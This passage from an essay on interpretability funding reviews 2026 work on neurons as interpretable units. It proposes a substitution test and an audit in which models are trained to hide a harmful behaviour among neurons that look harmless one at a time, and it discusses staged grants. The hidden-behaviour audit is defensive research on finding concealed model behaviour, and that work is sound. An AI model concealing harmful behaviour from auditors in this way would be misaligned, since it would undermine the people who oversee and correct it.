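On 10 November, Goodfire published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. They tested their descriptions in several ways, including by predicting when neurons would fire and by writing new inputs. They also compared neurons with random directions in the activations, which is the right kind of check for whether an investigator would find meaning in anything. But Cammarata is one of the five authors, so the paper isn't an independent replication.

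Two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its Fellows Program, came closer to one. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. They checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

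In one of their examples, a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both when the prompt is about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron has two unrelated jobs if a job is defined by the neuron's inputs, but only one if it is defined by the output. Their result therefore supports a version of Cammarata's claim but does not reproduce his 90% figure.

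A third check comes from *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. It points out that Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. Goodfire kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of each layer, and the model's prediction loss rose by just 2.9%. The post applied the same limit to 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold.

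For anyone who wants to explain a whole computation, the number of neurons matters more than the share. The result comes from a short post by a pseudonymous account, so somebody should repeat the experiment. It measured how many neurons a model needs, not whether they make sense, so it doesn't contradict the claim about neurons having single jobs.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a second post by the two Anthropic researchers, comes closest to what a funder needs to know. It reports that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though generally better than keyword search. Steering models with neurons works about as well as steering them with trained methods, and neurons help auditors find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. SAEs also did better at discovery than at detecting known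 concepts, but unlike SAEs, neurons need no extra training.

### A result that would justify moving researchers

A second audit of Qwen3-32B shouldn't change many researchers' minds, whether it finds 80% or 95%, because the critics question how a single job is defined and whether findings about single neurons extend to whole computations. Two other tests address those doubts directly.

The first is the substitution test that Gao proposed for features, applied to neurons. One AI model describes each neuron in a layer, a second predicts the neurons' activations from the descriptions alone, and researchers replace the real activations with the predictions. Loose descriptions would give bad predictions, and the network would fail. Bushnaq's scale suggests that a model with a whole layer replaced should perform at least as well as one trained with half the computing power, which is far better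 than he thought SAEs did in 2024. The test should then cover several layers in a row, since errors can build up.

Passing that test wouldn't answer Nanda's objection, because accurate predictions for every neuron would reproduce a dangerous combination of neurons without anyone noticing it. The second test should therefore use models in which the harmful behaviour comes from neurons that look harmless one by one. One team would train 20 such models, and two separate groups of auditors would look for the behaviour, one using neuron descriptions and the other using SAEs, probes and ordinary prompts. If the first group finds it in 16 models and the second in 8, luck is an unlikely explanation, because equally good methods would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. With ten models and the same success rates, they would produce such a gap about 17% of the time.

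The funder should decide beforehand what each combination of results means. If neurons pass both tests, moving researchers towards ambitious work is justified, because researchers would have units they can describe accurately and some evidence that the descriptions together explain what a model does. If neurons pass only the hidden-behaviour test, they are a good auditing tool and the money should go to audits. If they pass only the substitution test, the case for basic research is somewhat stronger, but a large move would be premature. If they fail both, the allocation should stay as it is.

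People who think the essay warrants only a modest change of view could still reasonably want to move some money. In the invented example, a funder who starts out thinking the programme has a 20% chance of working would move money on evidence only a third more likely if it works than if it doesn't. If the funder starts at 5%, the evidence must be more than six times as likely, and nothing published so far seems that strong.

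### Who should run it

A university or a nonprofit is the best choice to run both tests. Goodfire has the most experience with the method, but IBTimes UK reports that investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February, and readable neurons would be very good for its business. DeepMind's team also has the skills, but it has publicly moved away from ambitious work, and its leader has already called the essay a minor update. Both companies should compete, preferably with Goodfire using neuron descriptions and DeepMind choosing the strongest simple methods. The university or nonprofit should write the rules, build the models and score the results.

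Researchers can run both tests on open models. Qwen3-32B takes up 64 GB at two bytes per weight, so it fits on a single A100 with 80 GB of memory. Running it over a billion tokens takes about 140 GPU-hours under the earlier assumptions, which is just over 1% of the typical academic allocation. The substitution test takes more compute, because predicting 10,000 neurons on only 1,000 tokens requires 10 million predictions. A university could start with a small model and ask a funder to pay for running the larger one.

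The funder needs a lab's cooperation only if the tests succeed, and by then it would know enough to justify the trouble of negotiating access. Cammarata reports similar results for Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters, but outsiders can't check whether the neurons of an unreleased Claude are equally readable.

### Staged funding

A funder can turn a test like this into a grant by writing down four things before the work starts. The amounts and thresholds below are illustrative.

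1. The decision. In December 2027, the foundation will either move $4 million from pragmatic grants to research on circuits made of neurons, or leave the money where it is.
2. The test. A university team will run the substitution test on two open-weight models, and a nonprofit will run the hidden-behaviour test on 20 models.
3. The threshold. The foundation will move the money if substitution in one layer keeps the model as good as one trained with half the computing power, and if auditors with neuron descriptions find at least 16 hidden behaviours while the others find no more than 8.
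4. The date of review. Both teams will report by 1 November 2027, and someone with no stake in either programme will check the results.

The threshold matters most, because people can easily explain away a disappointing number once they have seen it. If 13 hidden behaviours might justify half the money, the foundation should say so at the start. It should also limit the number of repeat tests, since a team that can keep trying will eventually pass by luck.

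Using the first stage of the programme as the pilot can save money. In the earlier example, suppose the first 5 of the programme's 25 pays for work as informative as the strong pilot. The foundation always spends that 5. It continues 32% of the time, spending another 20 for an expected return of 50, so the plan is worth 0.32 × (50 − 20) − 5 = 4.6. With a separate pilot costing 5, the plan would be worth only 8 − 5 = 3.

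However, a staged project can be worth continuing even if it was not worth starting. Once the foundation has spent the first 5, the remaining work needs only a 20% chance of success to break even. If the weak pilot passes, the chance is 24%, so continuing makes sense even though the plan as a whole loses 3.4 on average. A funder therefore has to evaluate the whole plan before paying for the first stage.

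### Protecting slow research

Early reviews can lead funders to abandon slow research that is worth funding. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a theory programme has a 30% chance of working, with the same cost of 25 and value of 100, so that funding it outright is worth 5. Good theory rarely produces much in a year, so a good programme passes the first annual review 25% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. If the foundation pays the full cost only after a pass, the plan is worth 0.3 × 0.25 × 100 − 0.215 × 25, or about 2.1, less than half the value of funding the programme outright. Even after a fail, the chance of success is still about 29%, which is high enough to justify the cost, so the foundation should fund the programme anyway.

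Repeated reviews make this worse. A good programme with an 80% chance of passing each of five annual reviews has a 33% chance of passing them all. Researchers will also notice what passes, and a team that has to show progress every year will choose work with a metric that improves every year, as reconstruction error did.

The same danger applies to work on neurons if progress speeds up over time. Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata's argument that understanding compounds, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing. If so, an early test on one layer could fail even though a much larger effort would succeed. But DeepMind's two-week check-ins suit exploratory projects, which can produce a useful clue quickly.

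A funder can protect slow work by making part of the budget exempt from annual reviews. It should set the size of this share by how much it values ambitious success, and fix it for several years so that one exciting pragmatic result doesn't lead the funder to spend the money elsewhere. Researchers funded this way would still publish what they learned, including failures, but nobody would cancel their work for missing an annual target.

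Protecting long-term projects also keeps some bad ones alive, and applicants with weak results will want to call their work long-term. The funder can ask each of them to name a result that would be noticeably more likely within two years if the project were going to succeed. Applicants who can name one belong in the staged part of the budget. ARC's theorists might try in good faith and be unable to name one, and a single review after five or seven years would do them less harm than five annual reviews.
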